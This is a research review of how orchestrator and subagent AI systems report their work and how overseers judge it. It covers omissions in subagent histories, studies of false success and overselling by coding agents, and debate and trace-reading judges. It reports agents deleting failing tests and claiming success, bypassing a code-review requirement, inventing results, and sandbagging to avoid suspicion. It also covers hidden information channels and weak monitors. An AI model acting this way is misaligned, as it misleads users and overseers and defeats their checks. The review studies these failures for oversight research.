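Li and colleagues compared subagents' accounts of their work with their traces to see what the accounts left out. The subagents did chores in simulated phone apps, and an orchestrator studied their past work to write better instructions for the next batch. In one version of the experiment, subagents had to write up their own histories. The researchers read 24 of these, and every one omitted or changed something. Some left out failed steps, and others put a placeholder where a result should have been. One recorded the contents of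 a different folder from the one the subagent had listed.

One subagent had to mark old email in an inbox and an outbox as read. It kept starting again, clearing its history in 8 of its 10 turns, and hit four errors. One attempt marked the inbox messages as read and then failed on a message in the outbox, so the last attempt found nothing left to mark in the inbox. The grader passed the task. The final history described the last attempt accurately but left out the earlier ones. From it, the orchestrator would have concluded that the inbox had never contained anything to mark and that nothing had gone wrong.

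There is no sign that the subagent was hiding anything. Careless note-keeping produced the same result as concealment, which is a reason not to infer bad intent from a clean report. The orchestrators' wording also mattered, since two of them had started asking for summaries. The damage to results was modest at most. Subagents completed 74.2% of tasks when they returned the system's own record of their work and 71.1% when they returned histories they had written themselves, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

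### Does the orchestrator know when to doubt?

In the web-search study, orchestrators openly questioned or rejected only 2.6% of subagents' answers on older facts and 3.2% on newer ones, though about a third of the delegated systems' final answers on newer facts were wrong. This is close to what Aghion and Tirole's model predicts for an overseer who has the right to overrule but knows too little to use it.

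When orchestrators did object, they usually had good reason, because they challenged no more than 0.3% of the correct answers. In one exception, gpt-oss, as orchestrator, rejected a subagent's correct date of 2016 for the novel *A Gathering of Shadows*. It concluded, "Subagent is wrong," because it believed the book came out in 2022.

More often, orchestrators assigned the same task again. They did this after 6.6% of answers on older facts and 8.6% on newer ones. The rates for correct answers were 6.4% and 8.8%, so orchestrators asked again about as often when the first answer was right as when it was wrong. GPT-5 repeated tasks the most, up to 54% of them on older GDP figures. A bare "2016" looks the same whether the subagent found it on the publisher's website or made it up, so an orchestrator has little basis for choosing which answers to check.

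Letting orchestrators decide when to delegate didn't solve the problem, since they also misjudged their own knowledge. Under optional delegation, they answered 21% of items from memory. In one case, gpt-oss dated *The Room on Rue Amélie* to 2021 and named the wrong author. When it had to delegate, it gave the correct year, 2018.

Newer models have some of the same trouble. *CLAWARENA-TEAM* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as orchestrators on 41 invented workplace projects. The orchestrator could read only text, and only in some of the folders, so it had to send subagents to look at images, listen to recordings and open the other folders. Every orchestrator had the same kinds of subagent, so differences in the scores come from how the orchestrators managed them. Claude Fable 5 completed 74.4% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 63.6%, and the weakest model, GLM-4.7-Flash,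 completed 34.5%.

Some orchestrators relied on a text transcript accompanying an image or recording and never sent a subagent to check the original. In a smart-home project, this produced a wrong humidity reading, even though a flag marked the transcript as unreliable. The projects' files also changed between tasks, and in one project about a product launch, the orchestrator acknowledged a correction in conversation but never added it to the document it was writing. A fuller report from its subagents would not have helped in that case, because the orchestrator already had the information.

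Xiong and colleagues consider permissions the main weakness. Under every orchestrator, subagents opened on average fewer than half of the files they were permitted to open. This is a security problem, because a subagent that misbehaves can do more damage with wider access. But some excess access is to be expected, because an orchestrator that has never seen inside a folder can grant exactly the right files only by luck. The researchers ran each model once and didn't test a single agent for comparison, so they can rank the orchestrators but can't measure how much was lost by delegating.

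### Telling agents to report more

To reveal hidden failures, Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents working on the newer GDP questions to report the address of every page they couldn't open.

| Model and set-up | Before | After | Same model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, forced delegation | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss, forced delegation | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
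| gpt-oss, optional delegation | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

With only 30 questions, changes of this size could be due to chance in either direction. Even if they are real, the instruction closed only about a sixth of GPT-5's gap and made gpt-oss worse. One likely reason is that a list of blocked pages rules out some sources for the figure without identifying one that has it. The orchestrator still can't search, so it has to brief another subagent, which knows nothing about the first attempt.

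The researchers also told agents not to repeat a search with only the wording changed, such as "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" followed by "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". On the book questions, Qwen's rate of such repeats fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.7%, while GPT-5's rose from 4.4% to 6.6%.

They doubt that simple rules would fix the other problems. A ban on adding details would have prevented the mix-up with the song, but in another case the orchestrator helped a subagent find the right book, *Sebring*, by adding the name of its author, Kristen Ashley. An orchestrator that had to accept every answer would have kept the correct date, 2016, but also every wrong one. Sending the orchestrator whole traces would restore the missing information but flood its context, as Garg found. The stored histories in Li and colleagues' system partly avoid this because the orchestrator could open only the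 parts it wanted, though it still had to choose which ones to read.

### When is delegation worth the loss?

Anthropic reported that its 2025 research system did 90.2% better on an internal test than its lead model, Claude Opus 4, alone. One task was to name all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while the orchestrator divided the companies among subagents and got the right answer.

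The two systems probably didn't use the same number of tokens. Anthropic reports that a multi-agent system typically uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a public test of web browsing, the number of tokens an agent used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the 90.2% may therefore come from more reading rather than better organization. Yang and Shi cite a 2026 study by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela that limited both kinds of system to the same amount of thinking. The single agent was best or tied for best at every limit except the lowest.

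Giving a single agent and a team of subagents equal token budgets is a fair test of organization, but it can understate how useful subagents are. A single agent can't use four times as many tokens if they won't fit in its context or if it loses track of them. This helps to reconcile Anthropic's result with the web-search study. Four or five books fit easily into one context, so delegation had little to offer there and its drawbacks were obvious. Information about the directors of dozens of companies doesn't fit as easily.

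*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across six benchmarks, using the same tools and matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, an orchestrator with subagents raised average success from 34.9% to 63.1%. One subagent could study regulation and news while others read company filings or looked at operations, without waiting for one another. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, the same arrangement cut success from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could craft a wall in three moves. The team had one subagent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and only a third do the crafting.

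An orchestrator made little difference on three other benchmarks. It had almost no effect on web browsing, and the relative losses were about 1% on office tasks and 3% on software repair. On command-line work the loss was 19%. From the whole set, Kim and colleagues derived a threshold above which adding more agents usually stops helping, which is when a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the published version of the study, describes this threshold as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle. The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help or hurt in 94% of the study's validation cases.

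Qwen partly fits that rule. It was the weakest of the four models in the web-search study, and forced delegation improved its accuracy in six of eight conditions, by up to 25 points on newer products. Its accuracy rose from 28% to 39% on newer Nobel prizes, but it also rose from 82% to 100% on older ones, where, under the rule, Qwen should not have delegated.

The rule predicted poorly in Yang and Shi's customer-service conversations. Their orchestrated system scored 28 points below the single agent on average, and it lost by 13 and 22 points in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. Without its token limit, the system at best matched the single agent and used 5.5 times as many tokens. The orchestrator's lack of information about the database tools probably explains some of the loss, though nobody knows how much. A job is also hard to divide in advance when the customer reveals information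 one message at a time.

Yuan and colleagues found the same split between everyday and command-line tasks with a second recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Their selective method gained 12 points over a single agent on the everyday tasks and lost 2 on the command-line ones. Adding layers of subagents lowered the everyday score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though the number of agents stayed capped at four. The score was 71.8 when subagents could not start subagents of their own, 66.4 with a second layer and 63.2 with a third. With one layer, the score also fell to 66.2 when the researchers stopped agents from fetching one another's results, so more than 5 of the 18 points this model had gained over working alone depended on subagents reading what the others had found.

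## How often do AI agents in real use give people a false picture of their work?

Experiments on delegation use tasks that researchers chose, so they can't show how often agents mislead people in ordinary work. Several studies from 2026 provide better evidence, mostly about coding agents, because programmers keep logs of their sessions and some publish them. The studies' figures for false reports range from 0.1% to 76%, largely because some are shares of all sessions and others are shares of failed tasks or of complaints.

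### A third of sessions, or one in fifty

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding-agent sessions for Transluce, a research organization that builds tools for inspecting AI agents. Somewhat more than half came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers, and the rest from Transluce's own work. Zhang looked for overselling, where an agent makes its work sound better than it is, and monitor evasion, where an agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, for instance by switching off tests.

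An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, read each session. To identify overselling, it collected the agent's claims, looked for evidence of each one in the trace, and decided whether someone who read only the agent's messages would get a wrong impression. A claim counted as overselling only if the agent had the accurate information in its own tool results or reasoning, or could easily have admitted that it hadn't checked. An orchestrator that sees a subagent's report but not its trace is in the same position as someone who reads only the agent's messages.

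Transluce wrote the judge's instructions in several rounds. Claude Fable drafted them from a description and some annotated sessions, and people revised the draft. They tested the draft on 100 random sessions, checked cases that the judge called severe, and compared its verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued as strongly as it could against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. The team reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

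A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live or a false report that hid the deletion of user data. It also counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant, such as reading a failing test and then reporting success, or inventing a result. A case in which the agent misread a log and believed its own claim did not count as severe.

| | Public sessions | Transluce's sessions |
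| --- | --- | --- |
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

A developer who started ten sessions a week would encounter a severe case of overselling about every five or six weeks if her sessions were like the public ones, or about every two years at Transluce's rate.

The 34.7% includes some minor cases. One agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the link was on a page behind a login the agent couldn't get past. The judge also rated each session by its worst moment, so a false claim counted even if the agent corrected it three messages later. The share of users who ended up with a false belief must be lower. The severe rate is more likely too low than too high, because the judge could call a case severe only if the transcript proved it. Transluce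 also found omissions hard to catch, since the judge had to search the whole transcript to confirm that something was missing.

### Different people, different jobs

The public developers and Transluce's staff differ in several ways that could explain the gap. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used the same public collection, reports that the developers in it opted in to public logging between January and April 2026. Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses that had a model label. Transluce's sessions come from one organization whose staff study agent failures as their job. They may give clearer instructions, choose different tasks or stop an agent sooner when it goes wrong. Nobody matched the two groups by task or model, so the data can't show which of these differences matter.

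A few people can also affect the rates substantially. Almost half of the severe monitor evasion in the public sessions came from one developer's sessions, possibly because that developer's projects had detailed review rules for the agents to break. Many other sessions had no review process for agents to evade.

For similar reasons, these data are a poor basis for ranking models. The judge found overselling in 62% of the 37 public sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17% of the 46 with Claude Opus 4.7, a newer and larger model. But these samples are small, and developers chose which model to use for each job. If they gave Haiku quick fixes with no tests and gave Opus projects where a test suite caught every mistake, the rates would differ even if the two models behaved identically. A fair comparison would require running both models on the same tasks.

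### The test that disappeared

In one public session, a developer asked an agent to update a project's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. One test kept failing, and the agent deleted it. "There's one test that I removed," it wrote in its reasoning, adding that most of the core functionality was intact. It then told the developer "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick, and claimed to have converted 16 tests in the file where it had deleted one.

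This agent had just noted the deletion in its reasoning and knew that the developer wanted the tests converted, whereas a contract reader might not realize that a missing page matters. A developer who relied on the report would think the old test was still checking her program.

### Confident reports on failed tasks

Real sessions rarely have a known correct result to check an agent's work against, but in simulated tasks a program can compare the final state of a database with what it should be. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used this comparison to study what he calls false success, where an agent claims to have finished a task that it failed.

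The study's main data were 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents running on eight models. The agents failed 1,730 of the tasks. In 616 of those failures, or 36%, the agent claimed success in its last message. These false claims occurred in about 6% of all conversations. In one case, an agent told an airline customer that a $686 refund had gone to his card, but the database had no record of it.

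False success made up just under half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the current state independently. Advani suggests that independent checking may discourage false claims, but he had only one such setting, with 15 cases. The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen tended to reason that an action should have worked rather than check whether it had.

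On a second benchmark, in which coding agents used simulated phone apps, the agents recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs where they gave a verdict on their own work. Advani excluded from this figure two agent designs that always recorded success. The figure is a poor guide to current agents because the models tested included older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

For the customer-service tasks, a program sorted the failures by the wording of the last message. People who checked 200 of them agreed with the program 91.5% of the time. But the wording doesn't always show whether an agent invented a refund or issued a real one for the wrong amount. Simulated customers also can't call back a week later to ask where the money is, as a real customer might.

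Advani's results are also a reason to be cautious about Transluce's judge. He asked five older AI models to tell false successes from real ones, and they did little better than chance, apparently because they took confident closing words as evidence of success. Transluce used a newer model and told it to look for evidence of each claim, which should help. But if it has some of the same weakness, it will tend to miss the most confident false reports.

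### What people notice

People usually discover a false report by checking something the agent didn't show them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, access to a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

One researcher told an agent named Ash a made-up password and later asked Ash to delete the email about the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After some pressure, it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there.

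When a researcher asked another agent, Jarvis, for every email from a 12-hour period, it listed six. In this case, a single follow-up asking it to cross-check was enough to get a list of 18.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often they do. People who spend two weeks trying to break an agent will find more failures than people using it for work, but they may miss the dull ones that turn up in routine jobs.

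Tang and colleagues found 16,118 moments in 20,574 real coding sessions when a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of them, the agent had given an inaccurate account of its own work. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but objections overall became less frequent, so inaccurate accounts may not have become more common.

This method misses every false report that the developer believed or fixed without comment. The roughly 3,600 inaccurate accounts came from at most 18% of sessions, while Transluce's judge found overselling in nearly twice that share of the public sessions. The gap is in the direction one would expect if developers miss some false reports, but it doesn't measure how many they miss, because the two samples only partly overlap and the definitions differ.

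*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts from eight forums about AI. An AI classifier found 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a job in a way the user hadn't expected. Of the 6,623 failures in these posts, 17.3% were misrepresentations, most often an agent claiming to have done something it hadn't. One user learned only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed them all.

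People post on Reddit about failures that they noticed and that annoyed or surprised them, so their posts help identify the kinds of failure that exist but are a poor basis for counting them. The classifier also missed about a third of what human readers found.

The same researchers surveyed 73 people who used agents often. When the researchers asked for an example of a failure, only 36 participants gave a specific one, and the answers together covered 14 of the study's 23 types. The researchers then showed participants short scenarios, and at least one person recognized each type from experience. The number of people who had experienced a type was unrelated to how often participants recalled it unprompted or to its ranking on Reddit. Participants tended to rate the most serious failures as the hardest to notice.

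Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, so the survey can't give precise rates. It also misses false reports that respondents still believe, and people who use agents less often may be worse at spotting them.

All these studies count what agents told people, not what subagents told their orchestrators. A subagent's false report would appear in them only if the orchestrator passed it on. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes. An orchestrator can also add a falsehood. In one public session that Transluce describes, an orchestrator saw that a subagent had failed, made the changes itself against its instructions, and marked the work as a success.

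### Mistake, training or concealment?

A false report can come from a mistake, from training that rewarded looking successful, or from a deliberate attempt to hide something. Researchers usually can't tell which from the wording alone, just as they can't when an official leaves a complaint out of a report. They can learn more from the agent's reasoning and from what it did before and after the report.

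Ash's report looks like a mistake. The next day Ash wrote a public post about the episode, including the phrase "Nuclear options work", which would be odd if it were hiding a failure. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes another likely mistake. A coding agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to a different branch from the one the developer needed, and reported "Done". Nothing in that account suggests that the agent knew it had used the wrong branch. Advani's counts don't show intent either, because he compared the agents' claims with outcomes and not with what the agents had noticed.

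Even a severe case of misreporting may not be deliberate. One agent in the Transluce study had to interview a user about a software project, but its question tool was broken and all sixteen answers came back empty. After each one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had made a particular choice. It then saved these choices in a file for other agents, which would treat them as settled. Transluce counts this as severe because the agent invented the answers. But its private reasoning contained the same false statements as its report, so there is no sign that it knew the truth and hid it.

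The second possibility is that training produces overselling. If the automatic grader that scores a model's work during training can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, it will reward both. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that a model could therefore learn to aim for apparent success and keep doing so in real use.

The direction of the errors fits this explanation. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, found nine final reports that the evidence didn't support, and in all nine the agent claimed to have completed the task. In another 21 reports, agents admitted failure or only partial success, and the evidence contradicted none of them. If agents were just careless, some should have reported failure when they had succeeded. This isn't proof, because an agent that overlooks a bug will think its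 work is better than it is. But it suggests that an overseer can trust a report of failure more than a report of success, much as the agency head in the budget model learns least when her subordinate asks for a lot of money.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested more directly whether training can make a model act according to what its grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from earlier and later in one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and later found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool.

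| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about what the grader wanted changed the earlier version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the later version's by 78. The documents always said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite, so the later version was mostly following the grader's supposed preference over its developers'. A second test, in which models could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

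These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't indicate how often the models people use will mislead them. Breaking a promise is also different from overselling a finished job. But the experiment shows that a model's honesty can depend on what it expects a grader to reward, and that this dependence became stronger with training. The strategic models of reporting assume this kind of adjustment to an audience.

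Training could also lead to false reports without any such calculation. A companion article by the same researchers, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that a model can learn a narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about rewards. A model with that habit isn't trying to deceive anyone, whereas one that works out what its grader will reward and then misleads it on purpose is concealing something, even though training gave it the motive.

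To show that an agent concealed something, we need evidence that it knew the truth and acted to keep it from its overseer. The agent that deleted the test knew what it had done, because it wrote it down. The evidence that it tried to hide the deletion is weaker, since it may have thought that one test out of many wasn't worth mentioning.

Another agent in the Transluce study found that it couldn't merge its code into the main version of a project without a reviewer's approval. It removed the requirement, merged the code and put the requirement back, telling the user only "Merging now". The agent clearly meant to avoid the review, but it is less clear whether it restored the requirement to hide this or just to tidy up.

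In the clearest case, which Højmark and colleagues cite from Anthropic's own account, a Claude Mythos model got unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. It deliberately submitted a worse solution and gave as its reason that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Agents have also gotten information through channels their overseers didn't know to watch. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents pooled information in a shared store that their overseers had not approved, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

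METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a nonprofit that assesses AI models from outside the labs, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and was deceptive, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. METR picked the cases partly because they were interesting, so they don't show how common such incidents are. About half come from reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published about their own models. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies didn't disclose or never caught.

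## Can an overseer with less context still judge the work?

Researchers who study false reports can usually read the trace, but the overseer who has to accept or reject the work often can't. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, called this the informed oversight problem. To judge how good an action is, an overseer must be able to find out all the relevant information the agent had. In one example, an AI being trained to produce original art copies an obscure painting. The AI has the information that the picture is a copy, but the person scoring it may see only a good picture and reward the plagiarism.

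The missing contract page raises the same problem. A reader that never saw page 12 can write exactly the same report as one that had the complete contract. The orchestrator then can't tell from the reports which reader missed the page, however capable it is. It needs more information, such as a list of the pages each reader saw.

If an overseer demands an explanation with every action and gives low marks to anything it can't follow, it rewards the agent for being convincing, even when the work isn't good. It is also unclear what it means to follow an action, since every action has some consequences that nobody has thought of. And the overseer wouldn't mark down the report on the incomplete contract, because that report is easy to follow.

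Looking at the outcome may not help either. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that predicts what cameras will show. People use its predictions to choose the actions with the best-looking footage, but some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The AI accounts for the tampering in its predictions, so it has the information the overseer needs, but the footage looks fine.

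### What changes when the judge sees more

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested the case of identical reports directly, using a simulated customer-support desk and a scripted agent that always followed the written refund procedure. Mohammadi then copied the correct runs and put one fault in each copy, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. For four of the six kinds of fault, the final reply to the customer was word for word the same as in the correct run.

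An AI judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the kind. It flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often, so its flags didn't help distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs. The instructions mattered as well as the access, because the gap between its flag rates on faulty and correct runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69 when it saw every step but had to judge only the reply.

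Seeing the steps didn't help every judge. A smaller model with the same view and instructions flagged all 100 correct runs, so its problem was ability rather than context. The larger model was also bad at catching promises that the agent had invented in its reply: it caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 cases. The test was easy in another way, because the judge had a written procedure that specified what to look for, whereas a contract reader's instructions may not mention missing pages.

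An agent can also express doubts in its trace but leave them out of its final report. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents worked in folders containing a planted file with the same name as a software module, which a program could load by mistake. The planted code ran in 62 trials. Agents showed awareness of a risk somewhere in the trace in 74% of these trials, but mentioned the security issue in their final reports in 21%. Some reports mentioned the issue but falsely denied that the code had run.

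Even a full trace has gaps. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that if an agent runs a helper script, the trace records one command but not the files the script changes or the websites it contacts. An overseer can fill some of these gaps by inspecting what the work left behind, such as files, accounts and databases. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gave an AI judge the trace, tools for inspecting the final state, or both. In three simulated environments, the trace-only and state-only judges both gave a verdict on 127 runs in which the agent had done harm.

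| Who caught the harm | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Both judges | 66 |
| Only the judge that inspected the state | 33 |
| Only the judge that read the trace | 10 |
| Neither | 18 |

In one run, the agent replaced a user's saved payment card with a decoy. In the trace, this looked like an ordinary card being saved, and only the judge that inspected the environment's state caught the substitution. But that judge couldn't tell a deleted document from one that had never existed. It also missed runs where the agent did harm by obeying a bad instruction without changing anything in the environment.

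Flagging a run whenever either judge objected would have caught 86% of these harms, compared with 78% for the state-only judge and 60% for the trace-only judge. A single judge given both kinds of evidence missed more harms than the state-only judge. In one environment it made about half as many tool calls, perhaps because the trace seemed to make further checking unnecessary. The state-only judge also raised more false alarms, flagging 14 of 86 harmless runs, while the trace-only judge flagged 6.

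Traces sometimes include the agent's reasoning. Mohammadi cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues as evidence that monitors that read this reasoning can far outperform those that see only actions and outputs. But a monitor also has to understand what it reads. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), two AI monitors read the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an agent that sometimes leaked a secret, and scored each step for signs of a leak, with the secret itself masked. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, the monitors scored 0.60 and 0.36. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states as it wrote the same reasoning, scored 0.93, so it picked up warning signs that these monitors couldn't get from the text. One of the monitors was GPT-5-nano, a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

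### When two informed agents argue

An overseer who can't see the evidence can have two agents who have seen it argue for opposite answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories, typically around 7,000 tokens long, that they weren't allowed to read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo with access to the story debated for three rounds. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In both cases, a tool marked quotations that matched the story exactly.

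| What the judge had | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question only | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | 89%, from an earlier study | 93% |

The debate gave AI judges about three-fifths of the improvement that reading the story would have given them. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. This is probably because a debater gains by bringing up whatever the other side left out, and with a single adviser nobody has that motive. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many human judges in an earlier experiment went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

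The quotation tool also let judges trust part of what they read, but a tool like this can confirm only text that is in the file. Neither debater could quote the missing page 12. One of them could show the gap by quoting the end of page 11 and the start of page 13, but only if it noticed the gap and pointing it out helped its side. If both overlooked it, the judge would be no better off than with one report.

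*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on nine kinds of task. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped, though not as much as giving the judge the article. When everyone had the same material, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but the adviser was easier to beat because it had to defend a wrong answer half of the time. A subagent normally reports its own conclusion, so a fairer comparison lets the adviser choose which answer to defend. Judges then believed a single adviser about equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In a debate, they were much better at spotting a wrong choice and slightly worse at recognizing a right one.

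Newer experiments have mostly looked at gaps in ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gave AI judges a coding or logic problem and a stronger model's answer, then added a critic that could agree or disagree with it. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two failed pairings, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. One critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

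Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known technologies, with Claude Opus 4.5 as adviser or debater. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged, at around 50%. But 57.6% is still close to what guessing between two answers would give, and far below the 88% that Khan's human judges reached, perhaps because the debaters had no source text from which to give verified quotations.

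Among AI judges in the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. A developer who puts a weak orchestrator in charge of stronger subagents therefore can't assume that having the subagents argue will help.

People who know little about a question are also less able to resist a wrong answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models were as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for the truth if the listener initially had low confidence. They were relatively less persuasive when arguing for falsehoods to people who were already confident of the truth. But confidence is an unreliable defence, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

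A judge's verdicts can become less reliable if a model trains against them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, its marks kept rising while the share of correct answers eventually fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. The critic needed a limit of 150 words or fewer because, in early trials without one, it won almost every time by writing at length.

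### How well human reviewers hold up

A person could in principle read everything her agents read. At 250 words a minute, the purchasing manager would need about 15 hours to read the five batches of contracts, and just over a minute to read the orchestrator's note.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing an agent's work wears people down even when they have time for it. Agents keep asking for permission to continue, and users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Over time, people also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes, because the agent now does the work that kept those skills fresh. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983, since operators become less prepared to step in when a machine fails as it takes over more of their work.

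Reviewers also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They warn that these habits could also affect training, because models may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries if their developers count a tired user's approval as a sign of success.

Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from self-reports. One study they cite as initial evidence measured brain activity in people writing essays, not supervising agents. They suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work gets more complicated. Either could mean that the reviewer has become less attentive. But if an agent's error rate has fallen from 10% to 1%, a reviewer who spends less time on each item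 may be using her time well. A better test, which they also propose, is to plant known errors and count how many she catches.

They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, they argue, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while they are under way. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up.

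The survey by Mittal and colleagues gives the objection some support. People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only found it plausible, which suggests that reviewers learn where to look. The link could also run the other way, since people who are good at noticing a failure are more likely to know they have experienced it. The survey also relied on these ratings and did not count how many failures people caught.

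The human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment scored high, which is stronger evidence that people can judge well with limited context. They also had a fair idea of when they were likely to be right. But they were the best 21 of 30 people trained for the task, and judging was their whole job. Their results are little evidence of how well a developer would judge her fortieth approval request of the day. Neither study followed reviewers long enough to test whether using agents erodes their skill.

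### What the result alone can settle

Whether an overseer needs the subordinate's context depends on the claim. If an agent reports that two numbers multiply to give a third, anyone can check by multiplying them, without knowing how the agent found them. If it reports that a contract has a penalty clause on page 9, the overseer can read page 9. But if it reports that the contract has no penalty clause, the overseer can't confirm this by reading only the pages the agent cites, because the clause could be on another page.

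| Claim | Is the result enough? | What else the overseer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| These two numbers multiply to give this one | Yes | Nothing |
| The penalty clause is on page 9 | Yes, with the contract to hand | Nothing |
| The contract has no penalty clause | No | Evidence that the reader saw every page |
| The customer received a $686 refund | Yes, with access to the payment records | Nothing |
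| The agent checked that the customer was eligible | No | The steps before the refund |
| The program passes its tests | Only partly | Whether the agent changed or removed any tests |
| The picture is original | No | What the agent copied from, if anything |

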